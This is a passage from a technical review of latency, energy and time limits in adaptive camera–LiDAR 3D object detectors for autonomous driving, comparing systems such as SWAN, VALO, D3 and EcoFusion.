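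Memory access affects cost even when the data isn't sparse. Lis, Kryjak and Gorgoń (2025), in *LiFT*, designed a LiDAR detector for a small reprogrammable chip. The chip can theoretically do 2,048 MACs per clock cycle at 300 MHz, or 614.4 billion per second, which allows 61.4 billion per scan at 10 scans a second. Among earlier detectors that had reached that scan rate on such chips, the largest needed 50 billion MACs and the average was about 30 billion, so they set their limit at 30 billion. Fetching a value from the chip's own memory takes a few cycles, while fetching it from external memory takes a variable number, in the tens or more, and uses much more energy. They also chose sparse convolutions, which skip empty cells and save 50 to 80% of the operations, though the bookkeeping offsets some of the saving.

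Barba Roque and Cruz showed that the relationship between operation count and latency is irregular for single convolutions on the same card that Wu and colleagues used. When they enlarged the filter and shrank the map to keep the operation count constant, the time rose roughly with the square of the filter size. For layers with 150 features, however, it dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 ms once the filter grew past 19 cells. Beyond that size, these layers ran faster than layers with 100 features, which need less than half the arithmetic. In another test, layers whose number of output features was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20% faster than their neighbours. They suspect that these irregularities come from the sizes of the card's cache and memory bus, and from Nvidia's software, which switches between convolution algorithms depending on the input. A correction formula from the earlier study underestimated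 most of their timings, often by about half.

Operation counts are still a useful guide to energy and latency within one family of networks. Across convolutional networks, *CARB* (2026) found that they had correlations of 0.91 with energy and 0.89 with latency. In SWAN's even-split results, each extra GFLOP adds about 0.11 ms at every step from 4 to 16 layers, because the mix of camera and LiDAR layers never changes. But *CARB* also found that changing the numerical precision, which doesn't affect the operation count, changed the energy per GFLOP by a factor of up to 1.37. Wu and colleagues' main results include GFLOPs and latency but not energy, so they don't show how much energy SWAN saves.

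### What one layer costs

In SWAN, a LiDAR layer takes about three times as long to run as a camera layer, but Wu and colleagues report that the camera layer needs about 2.4 times as many FLOPs. Their table allows a rough check. An even split of 16 layers includes all 8 LiDAR layers, so the full network adds only four camera layers. These add 94.6 GFLOPs and 3.9 ms, or about 24 GFLOPs and 1 ms each. Subtracting the camera layers' share from the difference between the even splits at 4 and 16 layers gives about 9 GFLOPs and 2.7 ms per LiDAR layer.

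A cap of eight layers therefore permits very different running times. Eight camera layers add about 8 ms to the running time and eight LiDAR layers about 22 ms, even though the LiDAR layers need less than half the arithmetic. A cap on GFLOPs would be worse, since it would favour the slower choice. At a budget of 4 layers, the controller does slightly less arithmetic than the even split but takes 4.9 ms longer, partly because it tends to move layers to the LiDAR, as it does in darkness. At 16 layers, it can only move layers to the camera, and it does 41 GFLOPs more than the even split but takes only 0.7 ms longer.

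The same subtraction shows that, with every backbone layer removed, the network would still need about 297 GFLOPs and 91 ms on an RTX 4090 to prepare the LiDAR data and run the detection head and the light layers around the backbones. Wu and colleagues adapted the backbones because most of the computation happens there. The 20 layers do account for 54% of the GFLOPs, but only 27% of the latency. No layer budget can bring this network below 91 ms on this card, so SWAN also drops tokens before they reach the detection head.

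Wu and colleagues propose a budget in FLOPs or milliseconds as future work. An earlier adaptive network, ADMN, counted each video layer as three audio layers because the two required different amounts of computation. In SWAN, a LiDAR layer would count as three camera layers if the budget were meant to limit time. The controller would rank the layers as it does now and activate them in order until it reached the time limit. The ratio would need to be measured again on every computer, because one measured on a desktop card may not hold on a vehicle's chip.

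### The cost of deciding

An adaptive network takes time to choose what to compute. SWAN's controller takes 1.5 ms per frame on the RTX 4090. Its gates, small networks that decide whether to run each layer the controller selected, take 0.2 ms for a camera layer and 0.3 ms for a LiDAR layer. A camera gate has to skip more than one layer in five to save any time, and a LiDAR gate more than about one in nine. At a budget of 4 layers, the gates skipped nothing, so they added 0.6 ms of latency without changing the GFLOPs.

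Wu and colleagues found that these figures did not account for all the extra latency, and they attribute the rest to communication between the CPU and the graphics processor (GPU). Normally the CPU queues up work well ahead of the GPU, which keeps the GPU busy. When a gate decides whether to run a layer, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to compute the gate's result and then read it before launching or skipping the layer. Each exchange takes a fraction of a millisecond, which is a lot compared with the 1 ms a camera layer takes. On a slower computer the layers take longer, so the overhead matters less, which is consistent with the larger savings Wu and colleagues measured on a Jetson.

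### What compilation removes, and what it makes harder

In PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, the CPU launches operations on the GPU one at a time. A compiler such as TensorRT merges neighbouring operations and turns the network into a single graph that runs on the GPU. *Towards Accurate and Efficient 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced EMC2, notes that merging operations reduces memory traffic and the overhead of launching them. Tanaka and colleagues reduced BEVFusion's latency from 119 ms to 20 ms by compiling it.

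The compiler can merge two layers only if one always follows the other, and a gate between them means it may not. ONNX, a common format for moving networks between compilers, describes a fixed graph. Compiling every configuration separately is impractical for SWAN, because there are 4,845 ways to choose 4 layers out of 20. Compiling each layer on its own would work but would prevent merging between layers. TensorRT also supports conditions that the GPU evaluates without the CPU. Wu and colleagues suggest this approach for SWAN but have not reported trying it. EMC2 runs in ONNX form, which is easier for it because it chooses among only three detectors.

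Even a detector without branches can be awkward to convert. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025, *MLPerf Automotive*) prepared BEVFormer for a speed benchmark. The version of PyTorch it was written for could not export all of its operations, so they moved it to a newer version and modified several libraries it depends on.

Compilation can also change whether an adaptive or a static network is faster. If it shortened a camera layer from 1 ms to 0.3 ms and left the gate at 0.2 ms, the gate would have to skip two out of every three layers to break even. A study that compares uncompiled adaptive and static networks may therefore overstate how much adaptation would save in a vehicle, where engineers would compile the static network.

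### How often frames are late

A median latency does not show how slow the slowest half of the frames are. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, on an RTX 3090. Apollo ran on nuScenes recordings, in which a LiDAR scan arrives every 50 ms. Its LiDAR detector took 116 ms on average. After each scan, Apollo processed the newest one and discarded any others that had arrived in the meantime, so it lost 52.7% of the scans. Autoware's detection took 128.1 ms on average in a simulator, but it lost only 6.8%. At Autoware's usual 10 scans a second, a system that handled one scan at a time would lose over a fifth, so Autoware probably overlaps its processing stages.

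In both systems, latency rose with the number of detected objects. Pham and colleagues used this to build a stress test in the simulator. In the original run, the car changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the share of frames that took longer than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%. The median frame was on time in both runs and detection accuracy was consistent between them, but in the second the car stopped and never moved again, even when the lane change was safe. The system had dropped the late frames, and the tracker deleted any object that went undetected for over a second. When an object reappeared, the tracker treated it as new, with no history, so the system predicted its path badly and kept replanning.

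Individual networks also vary a great deal in latency. Liu and colleagues, whose rain tests showed detectors speeding up as objects disappeared, ran eleven driving algorithms repeatedly on the same input. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 ms, but its slowest run took 340 ms. DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel, averaged 149 ms, and its fastest and slowest runs differed by only 19 ms. Much of the variation in the detectors came from the last step, in which the CPU sorts through candidate boxes. For Faster R-CNN, the time this step took correlated at 0.98 with the number of objects found. SWAN's detection head starts from a fixed set of queries, so its latency should vary less at that stage, but the number of occupied LiDAR columns still changes with the scene.

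Methods that reuse or skip work can have especially long latency tails. *SSCATeR* (2025) speeds up a LiDAR backbone by reusing results from earlier scans. Its fastest run on a Jetson AGX Orin took 1.7 ms, but 20.6% of 10,000 runs took more than 10 ms, as did 67.6% on the older AGX Xavier.

Percentiles describe variation in latency better than averages. The 99th percentile is the latency that 99% of frames stay under. At 10 frames a second, one frame exceeds it every 10 seconds on average, and one exceeds the 99.9th percentile every 100 seconds. *MLPerf Automotive* uses the 99.9th percentile. MLCommons, the organisation behind it, requires 6,636 runs when each frame starts as soon as the last one finishes, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*. When frames arrive at a fixed rate, it requires 100,000 runs, which take 2.3 hours at BEVFormer's 12 frames a second. The fixed-rate test is closer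 to driving because one slow frame can delay the next. Only one of the nine submissions in the first round, in July 2025, used the fixed-rate test.

### Measuring an adaptive detector

Latency should be measured on the computer that will be in the vehicle. In the EMC2 tests, PV-RCNN, a LiDAR detector, took 45 ms on a desktop card and 1,787 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin. PartA2-Free, another LiDAR detector, was slower on the desktop card, at 124 ms, but faster on the Orin, at 1,064 ms. PointPillars took 41 ms on the desktop card and 972 ms on the Orin. *PRISA* (2026) reports 21 ms for PointPillars and a tracker together on a Jetson AGX Thor, after compiling the detector with TensorRT. The Thor is a faster board, but it is unlikely to be 46 times faster, so software probably explains much of the gap.

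Each power mode needs its own measurement, because scaling results from another mode by clock speed gives inaccurate values. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) timed networks on two smaller Jetson boards and found that, above a certain frequency, a faster GPU clock hardly helped because the time depended mainly on memory. Testing should discard the first runs, when the software is still loading, and continue until the board's temperature stops rising. Liu and colleagues fixed the clocks at their highest setting and closed all other programs. This makes results repeatable but measures best-case performance, so a second set of runs should include planning and the other onboard software competing for the processor and memory.

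Latency should be measured from the arrival of the sensor data to the output of the final object list. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) recommends processing one frame at a time at a fixed numerical precision, and including the time for data preparation, sensor alignment and the final processing of boxes. The measurement should also include the time spent moving data. A full-HD image occupies 6.2 MB, and Liu and colleagues found that the time to pass one between programs grew less predictable as more programs subscribed to it. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) measured a roadside system on a Jetson Orin NX from the sensor's timestamp to the final message. The system finished 95.76% of messages within 50 ms and 99.88% within 100 ms, so about one message every 83 seconds took longer than 100 ms.

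Latency tests have to include difficult frames. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 nuScenes scans, so an ordinary validation run contains very little heavy traffic. Results should give the median, 99th percentile, 99.9th percentile and maximum latency, along with the share of frames over the time limit. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that a single worst-case or average figure is rarely enough to act on, because running time depends on the scene and on what else is running on the chip.

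Some frames could take longer than the slowest one in a test. For a network like SWAN, a tester can get closer to the true maximum by forcing the slowest configuration the budget allows, with the permitted layers assigned to the LiDAR first, all gates open, and no tokens dropped. Token dropping has to be turned off because SWAN learns how many tokens to drop, with no fixed minimum, and could keep most of them in a crowded scene. The time limit should be based on this forced run.

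An accuracy score can also penalize late frames directly. *Quality at the Tail of Machine Learning Inference* (2022) defines "tail quality" as accuracy when answers slower than a chosen latency percentile do not count. In one of its tests, with the limit at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell by up to 1.7 points from 81.5%. L-mAP could do the same by moving each frame's objects forward by that frame's own latency. A network that is usually fast but slows down in heavy traffic would then lose points on the frames with the most objects.

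## Setting the time limit for perception

Many studies of driving perception give a vehicle 100 ms to process its sensor data. In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) based this limit on human reaction times because regulators had not set one. A driver's fastest action takes 100 to 150 ms, and an automated car should react faster than a person, so they chose 100 ms. Specifications from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, which had built a self-driving car, agreed with this limit. The paper also calls for a new result at least every 100 ms and for latency to be judged at the 99.99th percentile or the worst case.

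The argument for the 100 ms limit is weak. Lin and colleagues also report that drivers take 600 ms to react when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they don't, so a car that needed 300 ms would still react sooner than most people. The reasoning doesn't depend on the car's speed, the road surface or the sensors' range. The limit also covers everything from the camera image to the driving decision, so a detector that takes the full 100 ms puts the whole system over the limit.

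The EMC2 paper, *Towards Accurate and Efficient 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, still sets a 100 ms limit for the whole path from sensor input to control command. Real vehicles don't always meet it. *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes commercial shuttles, limited to 20 mph, whose computers took 164 ms on average and 740 ms at worst. Even with only 4 layers, SWAN took slightly more than 100 ms on a desktop card, so a strict limit would rule it out whatever its accuracy, at least without compilation.

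Some experimental evidence supports a limit near 100 ms. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) tested a network that turns a camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, delaying each command by a fixed amount in the CARLA simulator. With delays up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed 8% or fewer of its routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each configuration had only 12 runs. Commands were also less frequent at the longer delays, so the test cannot separate the effect of delay from that of command frequency.

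Weng and Yun delayed the image the car steered by, whereas Tanaka and colleagues' planning test delayed only the positions of other road users. This difference may explain why a 500 ms delay lowered the driving score by only 0.03 in the planning test. A car that steers on old information corrects for errors it no longer has, and the corrections can grow. The 100 ms figure therefore probably suits steering better than object detection.

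### A limit from stopping distance

Detection has a more natural limit, which is that the vehicle must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle it has just detected. At the highest safe speed v,

v·t + v²/(2a) = R

where t is the total reaction time in seconds, a the braking deceleration and R the distance at which the system detects the obstacle. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for speed gives v = a·(√(t² + 2R/a) − t).

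On a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², a detection range of 60 m and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the square root is 5.5, so v is 4 × (5.5 − 0.5), or 20.0 m/s (72 km/h). The table shows how v changes with the reaction time or the detection range.

| Case | Range | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 m | 0.50 s | 20.0 m/s |
| 50 ms slower | 60 m | 0.55 s | 19.8 m/s |
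| 10% less range | 54 m | 0.50 s | 18.9 m/s |
| 10% less range, 300 ms faster | 54 m | 0.20 s | 20.0 m/s |

A car moving at 20 m/s travels one metre in 50 ms. If a network skips layers to save 50 ms but loses more than one metre of its 60 m detection range, the car is less safe. Losing 6 m would require a saving of 300 ms to compensate. In poor visibility, a small loss of range can therefore outweigh a large saving in time. This assumes that the skipped layers would have added range, which they cannot do when fog hides everything farther away from every sensor.

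In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in tests with a real vehicle and a replica pedestrian. They compared two camera detectors from the EfficientDet family. The slower one detected the pedestrian at 72 m and the faster one at 40 m. At 17 m/s the car needed 43.4 m to stop with the faster detector, so it would have hit the pedestrian. Their stopping distances imply braking at about 3.4 m/s² and reaction times of about 0.07 s with the faster detector and 0.57 s with the slower one. With those values, the equation gives a highest safe speed of 16.3 m/s for the faster detector and 20.3 m/s for the slower one, whose extra 32 m of range more than made up for its extra half second of reaction time.

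The faster detector becomes the better choice when something other than the detector limits the range. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, both detectors can detect them from the same moment. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.7 m to stop with the faster detector and 11.1 m with the slower one, so only the faster one prevents the collision.

Solving the equation for time gives the limit in such cases, t = D/v − v/(2a), where D is the distance at which the pedestrian appears. For D = 12 m and the same wet road, the limit is 0.40 s at 30 km/h. At 36 km/h, braking alone takes 12.5 m, so the car could not stop in time even if it reacted instantly. A faster reaction would still reduce the impact speed, from about 6.6 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s to 5.3 m/s with 0.3 s.

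When another car cuts in, the time available to react depends on the difference between the two cars' speeds. If the other car enters 10 m ahead and is moving 5 m/s slower, the car behind has almost 1.4 s to react. If it is moving 8 m/s slower, the time drops to 0.25 s. A single time limit for all driving would be too strict for the first case or too loose for the second.

Perception gets only part of t. On Yu and colleagues' shuttles, a command takes about 1 ms to reach the brakes, and the mechanism takes 19 ms to respond. Sensing takes almost half the computing latency, which leaves about 80 ms of the average 164 ms for perception and planning together. At the shuttles' typical speed of 5.6 m/s, the braking distance is 4 m. A shuttle can stop for an object 5 m away at the average latency, but in the worst case the object must be at least 8.3 m away. Yu and colleagues let radar and sonar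 trigger the brakes directly, so the shuttle can stop for objects as close as 4.1 m without a faster detector.

A planner may also need several frames before it can act. Gog and colleagues count the wait for eight sensor readings, enough to predict where a pedestrian is heading, as part of the reaction time. At 10 readings a second, this wait is about 0.8 s, while their detectors take 20 to 262 ms. The wait grows if the detector is too slow to use every frame.

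### When frames arrive faster than the detector finishes them

If a LiDAR delivers a scan every 100 ms and the detector takes 190 ms, software that queues and processes every scan falls 90 ms further behind with each one. After ten seconds it is working on a scan that is nearly five seconds old. Driving software therefore usually drops older scans and processes the newest. Apollo lost more than half of its scans this way in Pham and colleagues' tests. When only the slow frames take longer than the scan period, the drops come in bursts. In recordings from an Apollo vehicle, Gog and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile response time of perception was 3.3 times the mean, and that long responses forced the system to drop sensor messages.

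When a detector drops scans, it can either start on the newest available scan at once or wait for the next one. In the example, the detector finishes its first scan at 190 ms, when the newest scan is already 90 ms old. If it starts on that scan at once, the result will be 280 ms old when it arrives. If it waits 10 ms for a fresh scan, the result arrives only 10 ms later but is based on a scan taken 100 ms later.

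Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) pointed out this paradox in *Towards Streaming Perception* and developed streaming evaluation, a scoring method that accounts for it. The benchmark sends the system a video at its real speed. At the time of each frame, it compares the most recent boxes the system has finished with the current true boxes. A system that has finished nothing new is scored on its old boxes, so dropped frames lower the score. L-mAP does not count dropped frames, because it scores each frame when that frame's detections arrive.

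Li and colleagues labelled Argoverse driving video with 2D boxes at 30 frames a second. Under streaming evaluation, AP fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Part of this fall comes from the matching rule, since the box of a nearby car moves and grows quickly in the image, and a late detection soon fails the overlap test. The score rose to 17.8 with a better compromise between speed and accuracy, object tracking, motion prediction and good frame scheduling. It reached 20.3 in a simulation with unlimited processors, where no frame has to wait. Dropped frames therefore account for only a small part of the remaining loss, and most of it comes from the time each frame takes to process.

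Their benchmark can also account for planning time by comparing the boxes with the state of the road when the planner will finish. Its main practical drawback is that it needs frequent labels, but a slow, accurate detector can supply them. Scores based on these automatic labels correlated at 0.9925 with scores based on human labels.

*Benchmarking Perception to Streaming Inputs in Vision‐Centric Autonomous Driving* later extended the method to 3D detection, testing seven camera detectors in CARLA with labels 10 times a second. The ranking of the detectors changed with the camera's resolution and field of view, so a streaming score depends on the combination of detector, computer and camera. The paper also adds a switch that predicts how complex the next images will be and picks a suitable backbone, which improved the streaming scores.

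### Deadlines that change with the situation

The time available depends on speed and distance, so Gog and colleagues let it change while the car drives. In D3, a program called the deadline policy uses the car's speed and the predicted paths of other road users to set a total time for the whole chain from sensors to control. It then divides that time among the detector, tracker, planner and other components. Each component runs its most accurate version that usually finishes within its share.

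Some components will still overrun their time limits. When one does, a handler quickly produces a substitute output, such as the previous plan adjusted to the car's new position, so that the components waiting for it can start. The software also sends those components the reduced time remaining. After several missed deadlines, the policy can trigger a simple manoeuvre such as braking or pulling over.

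Gog and colleagues tested D3 in their own driving system on 50 km of difficult simulated roads. The system had 68% fewer collisions with D3 than when run in the usual way for robots, in which each component starts when its input arrives and nothing enforces a deadline. The reduction therefore reflects the benefit of having any deadlines as well as the benefit of changing them. The system missed 0.6% of its end-to-end deadlines without handlers and none with them. The policy mechanism added less than 1% to the response time.

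The test computer had two large desktop graphics cards, so it could keep detectors of several sizes in memory. Weng and Yun object that a small onboard computer often cannot. Their network runs at two image resolutions with one set of weights. Its normalization layers, which rescale the features, keep separate statistics for each resolution, but these statistics take up very little extra memory.

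In one test, a simple rule ran the network at 75% resolution and switched to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light. Traffic lights are small in the image, and the lower resolution had caused many more red-light violations without noticeably affecting lane keeping. With the switch, violations fell from 42 to 15 and the car had no collisions. The rule used the lights' exact locations, which a real car could approximate with a map, and needed no estimate of image difficulty.

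In one experiment, Gog and colleagues changed the deadline at random every second. The planner used all the time it had because it keeps refining its plan until the deadline. The detector often finished early because it could choose only among a few fixed sizes.

### Detectors that fit the time available

An anytime algorithm gives a better answer the longer it runs. Some can be stopped at any moment, while others, called contract algorithms, must know the time limit before they start. A network with early exits can be of the first type, and *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) uses early exits this way for camera images. Early exits suit 3D detection less well because every exit needs its own detection head, and these heads take a lot of computation.

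Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2024), in *VALO*, turned LiDAR detectors into contract algorithms by varying how much of the scene they process. They worked mainly with CenterPoint, which first processes the occupied cells of a 3D grid and then a flat map of the area. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, CenterPoint took 288 ms on average and 329 ms at the 99th percentile. The 3D stage alone varied from 54 ms to well over 100 ms, depending on how many cells were occupied and where. For each scan, VALO works as follows:

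1. It divides the detection area, 108 m square, into 18 strips 6 m wide and counts the occupied cells in each. It skips empty strips at either edge.
2. It starts from the strip after the last one it processed in the previous scan and considers taking all the strips. If the predicted time is too long, it removes one strip at a time until the rest fit.
3. It predicts the time for the flat map from a table, since that depends only on the number of strips. For the 3D stage, it splits the network into four blocks and estimates each block's time with a quadratic formula in the number of occupied cells. The later blocks' cell counts are not known in advance, so it uses those from the last time it processed the same strips.
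4. After the 3D stage, it checks the clock again and drops more strips if it is running late.
5. Meanwhile, it takes the objects it found earlier in the skipped strips and moves each one by its velocity times the time that has passed, allowing for the car's own motion. It then merges these forecasts with the new detections.

VALO also speeds up the detection heads. CenterPoint computes size, heading and velocity for every position on the map, then uses only the values at positions where it has found an object. VALO finds the objects first and computes the other values only at their positions, which more than halves the heads' running time without any loss of accuracy.

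The evaluation used 30 nuScenes scenes with a scan every 350 ms and deadlines from 350 down to 90 ms. If a detector was late, its previous result counted instead. CenterPoint began to miss deadlines below 350 ms, and its accuracy was zero at 220 ms. AnytimeLidar, an earlier method that skips parts of the flat-map stage and some of the heads, began to miss deadlines at 155 ms. VALO met deadlines down to 90 ms and was more accurate than both. With only the change to heads that need less computation, the detector reached at 285 ms the accuracy that CenterPoint had at 350 ms. A coarser version of CenterPoint with 20 cm cells was a reasonable alternative for part of the range, because its accuracy was only somewhat lower and held down to 155 ms.

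Soyyigit and colleagues got these results with the board running at its highest clock speeds and no other program on the graphics processor. The time predictions come from measurements under those conditions, so they would be too short on a board that had slowed down from heat or was sharing its graphics processor.

VALO can also be slow to detect new objects, because forecasting can move only objects it has already found. If a third of the strips fit the deadline, each strip is processed every third scan, and a pedestrian who steps into a strip just after it has been processed stays undetected for two more scans. At 10 scans a second, that adds 200 ms to the reaction time, even though every deadline has been met. All strips also have equal priority, so the road ahead is processed no more often than the pavement behind. The delay would hardly affect an average over nuScenes scenes, because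 most objects in them stay in view for many scans.

The same group has since moved from skipping strips to lowering resolution. *MURAL* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2025) lets a LiDAR detector scale its input to a resolution chosen for each scan. *On Exploring Input Resolution Scaling For Anytime LiDAR Object Detection* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2026) describes a single network that works at many resolutions and a scheduler that predicts the running time at each one, then picks the highest resolution that meets the deadline. On nuScenes, this method was significantly more accurate than earlier anytime LiDAR methods. In simulated driving, it consistently avoided collisions and also avoided needless stops in complex scenes. Lowering the resolution keeps the whole area in view on every scan, so detecting a new pedestrian doesn't have to wait until a particular strip is processed. But small and distant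 objects return few points, so they are likely to be harder to detect at low resolution. That would shorten the detection range, which matters most at speed on a wet road.

Agile3D, from Wang and Liu (2025), addresses the case where other programs share the processor, which VALO's tests left out. It is a LiDAR detector with several branches that need different amounts of computation. On Nvidia Orin and Xavier boards, it kept its accuracy high for time limits of 100 to 500 ms while other programs competed for the graphics processor. According to Purdue University's *Purdue’s AGILE3D stabilizes real-time lidar detection under resource contention*, a controller chooses the branch for each frame based on the content of the scene and the measured competition. Its developers are still working on latency spikes in the step that sorts the points into grid cells, which every branch has to wait for.

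## Switching between whole detectors

In the simplest family of adaptive detectors, which includes Agile3D, a gate chooses among several stored branches. The gate may be a small network or a set of rules. Each branch is an ordinary fixed network, so engineers can compile it and measure its latency before the vehicle drives. The gate is the difficult part because it must choose before any branch has produced a result.

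### Choosing sensors by predicted error

*HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022) is an early system that switches between detectors, built for a pair of cameras, a LiDAR and a radar. Each type of sensor has a stem, a short stack of layers that turns raw data into basic features. A gate uses these features to rank seven branches, and the system runs the few ranked highest and merges the boxes they predict. Four branches take one sensor each. The other three combine features from several sensors before detection, which is called early fusion. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges only the boxes.

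On RADIATE, a dataset of driving in varied conditions including fog, snow and darkness, the three highest-ranked branches scored 81.31 mAP, compared with 65.47 for all seven together. Malawade and colleagues concluded that adding sensor data can make detection worse, because a degraded sensor adds false boxes and shifts good ones out of place.

The size of that gap depends on how the system merges boxes. These two scores come from a method that lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes without deleting them, so each added branch leaves more false boxes in the output. With standard merging, which keeps only the most confident box in each overlapping group, the scores were 78.51 for three branches and 75.81 for seven. With weighted averaging, they were 74.54 and 73.96. The seven-branch scores for these two methods are 9 to 12 points lower in another table in the same paper, so the benefit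 of leaving sensors out is uncertain.

HydraFusion also saved little computation. In the worst case, its three branches took 73 ms and 3.28 J on Nvidia's Drive PX2, an older car computer, compared with 84 ms and 3.77 J for late fusion of all four sensors. The same team made energy part of the decision in *EcoFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022), which handles a frame as follows:

1. The stems process the data from every sensor.
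2. The gate predicts the loss of each configuration, meaning each branch or set of branches it could run. The loss is the error that training minimizes, and it covers both the class and the position of the boxes.
3. The system discards any configuration whose predicted loss is more than γ above the lowest.
4. From the rest, it picks the one with the smallest joint loss, (1 − λ) × predicted loss + λ × energy.
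5. It runs the chosen branches and merges their boxes.

The energy figures were measured in advance on the Drive PX2, which is possible because each configuration does the same work on every frame. Suppose the gate predicts a loss of 0.9 for four detectors that use 3.6 J, 1.1 for a pair that uses 1.5 J, and 1.6 for a single camera that uses 0.95 J. With γ at 0.5, the value used in all the tests, the cut-off is 1.4, which excludes the single camera. With λ at 0.01, the joint loss is 0.927 for the four detectors and 1.104 for the pair, so the system runs all four. It would choose the pair if λ exceeded about 0.09. Because λ weighs a unitless loss against energy in joules, a value that suits one computer won't suit another that uses less energy.

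Malawade and colleagues compared four gates:

- The rule gate uses a fixed choice for each type of scene, such as city or snow, and learns the type from outside sources such as a weather service, a map and the clock.
- The deep gate is a small convolutional network that predicts the losses from the stems' features.
- The attention gate adds a layer that can give more weight to informative parts of the features.
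- The oracle uses the true losses, calculated from the labels. It cannot work on the road, but it shows what perfect prediction would achieve.

The table gives results on RADIATE, using the attention gate for EcoFusion. For mAP, a predicted 2D box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, so the scores are not comparable with nuScenes scores.

| Method | mAP | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
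| Left camera only | 74.48 | 21.6 ms | 0.95 J |
| Right camera only | 79.00 | 21.6 ms | 0.95 J |
| Early fusion, cameras and LiDAR | 80.26 | 31.4 ms | 1.38 J |
| Late fusion, all four sensors | 77.98 | 84.3 ms | 3.80 J |
| EcoFusion, λ = 0 | 82.92 | 81.5 ms | 3.57 J |
| EcoFusion, λ = 0.01 | 84.32 | 35.1 ms | 1.53 J |
| EcoFusion, λ = 0.05 | 82.16 | 25.4 ms | 1.11 J |

With λ at 0.01, EcoFusion scored 6.3 points higher in mAP than late fusion, an improvement of 8.1% (the paper's text gives 9.5%, which does not match its table). It used 60% less energy and took 58% less time. Early fusion came closer to EcoFusion, scoring 4.1 points lower in mAP while using slightly less energy and time.

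EcoFusion's savings are better established than its accuracy gain. The left and right cameras belong to one stereo unit and feed identical networks, yet their scores differ by 4.5 points, more than EcoFusion's lead over early fusion. EcoFusion's test set may also have been small. It used the same dataset and 70:30 split as HydraFusion, whose published figures for how often its gates chose each branch are all multiples of 1/151, which suggests a test set of 151 frames.

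### How well the gate predicts

EcoFusion's results show that its attention gate missed most of the difference in loss between the larger and smaller configurations. With λ at 0.01, the system chooses a lower-energy configuration only if the predicted loss rises by no more than about 0.01 per joule saved. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 cut average energy by 2.03 J, so the average predicted loss can have risen by at most 0.02, but the actual loss rose by 0.17, from 0.915 to 1.089.

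The oracle's results suggest how much a gate could gain from predicting better. With λ at 0, when energy does not count, the oracle reached a loss of 0.808 with 1.72 J per frame. The attention gate reached 0.915 with 3.57 J, almost as much energy as late fusion. The best configuration for a frame is often a small one, but a gate that cannot identify it has to run many branches to avoid a high loss.

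A gate that minimizes loss does not necessarily maximize mAP. At λ = 0.01, the oracle had the lowest loss of the four gates but also the lowest mAP, 81.65. The rule gate scored 82.43, the deep gate 83.72 and the attention gate 84.32. These scores are weak evidence for any one gate, since mAP differs less between the gates than between the two cameras.

### Savings disappear in bad weather

Malawade and colleagues also estimated energy use by type of scene, this time including the sensors. They used the rule gate for these estimates, not the configuration that scored 84.32. Late fusion used 13.27 J per frame in every scene.

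| Scene | EcoFusion with rule gate | Change from late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2.87 J | −78% |
| Junction | 2.87 J | −78% |
| Rural | 3.81 J | −71% |
| City | 5.45 J | −59% |
| Night | 12.10 J | −9% |
| Rain | 13.29 J | about the same |
| Fog | 13.96 J | +5% |
| Snow | 13.96 J | +5% |

The average saving over the dataset was 51%, or 6.8 J per frame. About 1.8 J of that came from less computation. The rest came from assuming that unused sensors stop measuring, though the radar and LiDAR keep spinning because a stopped motor needs several seconds to get back up to speed. The learned gates could not save that energy, because they need data from every sensor before they can choose.

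A vehicle that drives mostly in clear weather would save a good deal of energy this way, but one whose computer overheats in a snowstorm would save none, because the rule gate then does slightly more computation than late fusion.

### Choosing by distance and confidence

EMC2, the system in *Towards Accurate and Efficient 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, chooses a detector for each frame based on the objects in the scene. A LiDAR network first produces candidate regions, each with a confidence score. EMC2 then applies fixed distance and confidence thresholds to choose one of three detectors, which the paper calls experts. The distance threshold is 35 m on nuScenes and 23.5 m on KITTI, an older driving dataset.

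- If every candidate is near and clear, the fast expert runs. It applies 2D convolutions to a top-down map of the LiDAR data.
- If some candidates are distant or unclear, but none is both, the middle expert runs. It uses 3D convolutions, which preserve more of the objects' shape.
- If any candidate is both distant and unclear, the most accurate expert runs. It adds camera features to the LiDAR features.

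On KITTI, the experts took 219, 468 and 526 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin. Choosing among them gave an average of 372.5 ms, 29% less than running the most accurate expert on every frame, with almost identical accuracy. This is good evidence that many frames did not need the camera. The biggest reduction in time, however, came from compressing the image features before fusion, which cut the most accurate expert's time from 1,320 to 526 ms. A static detector could use the same technique.

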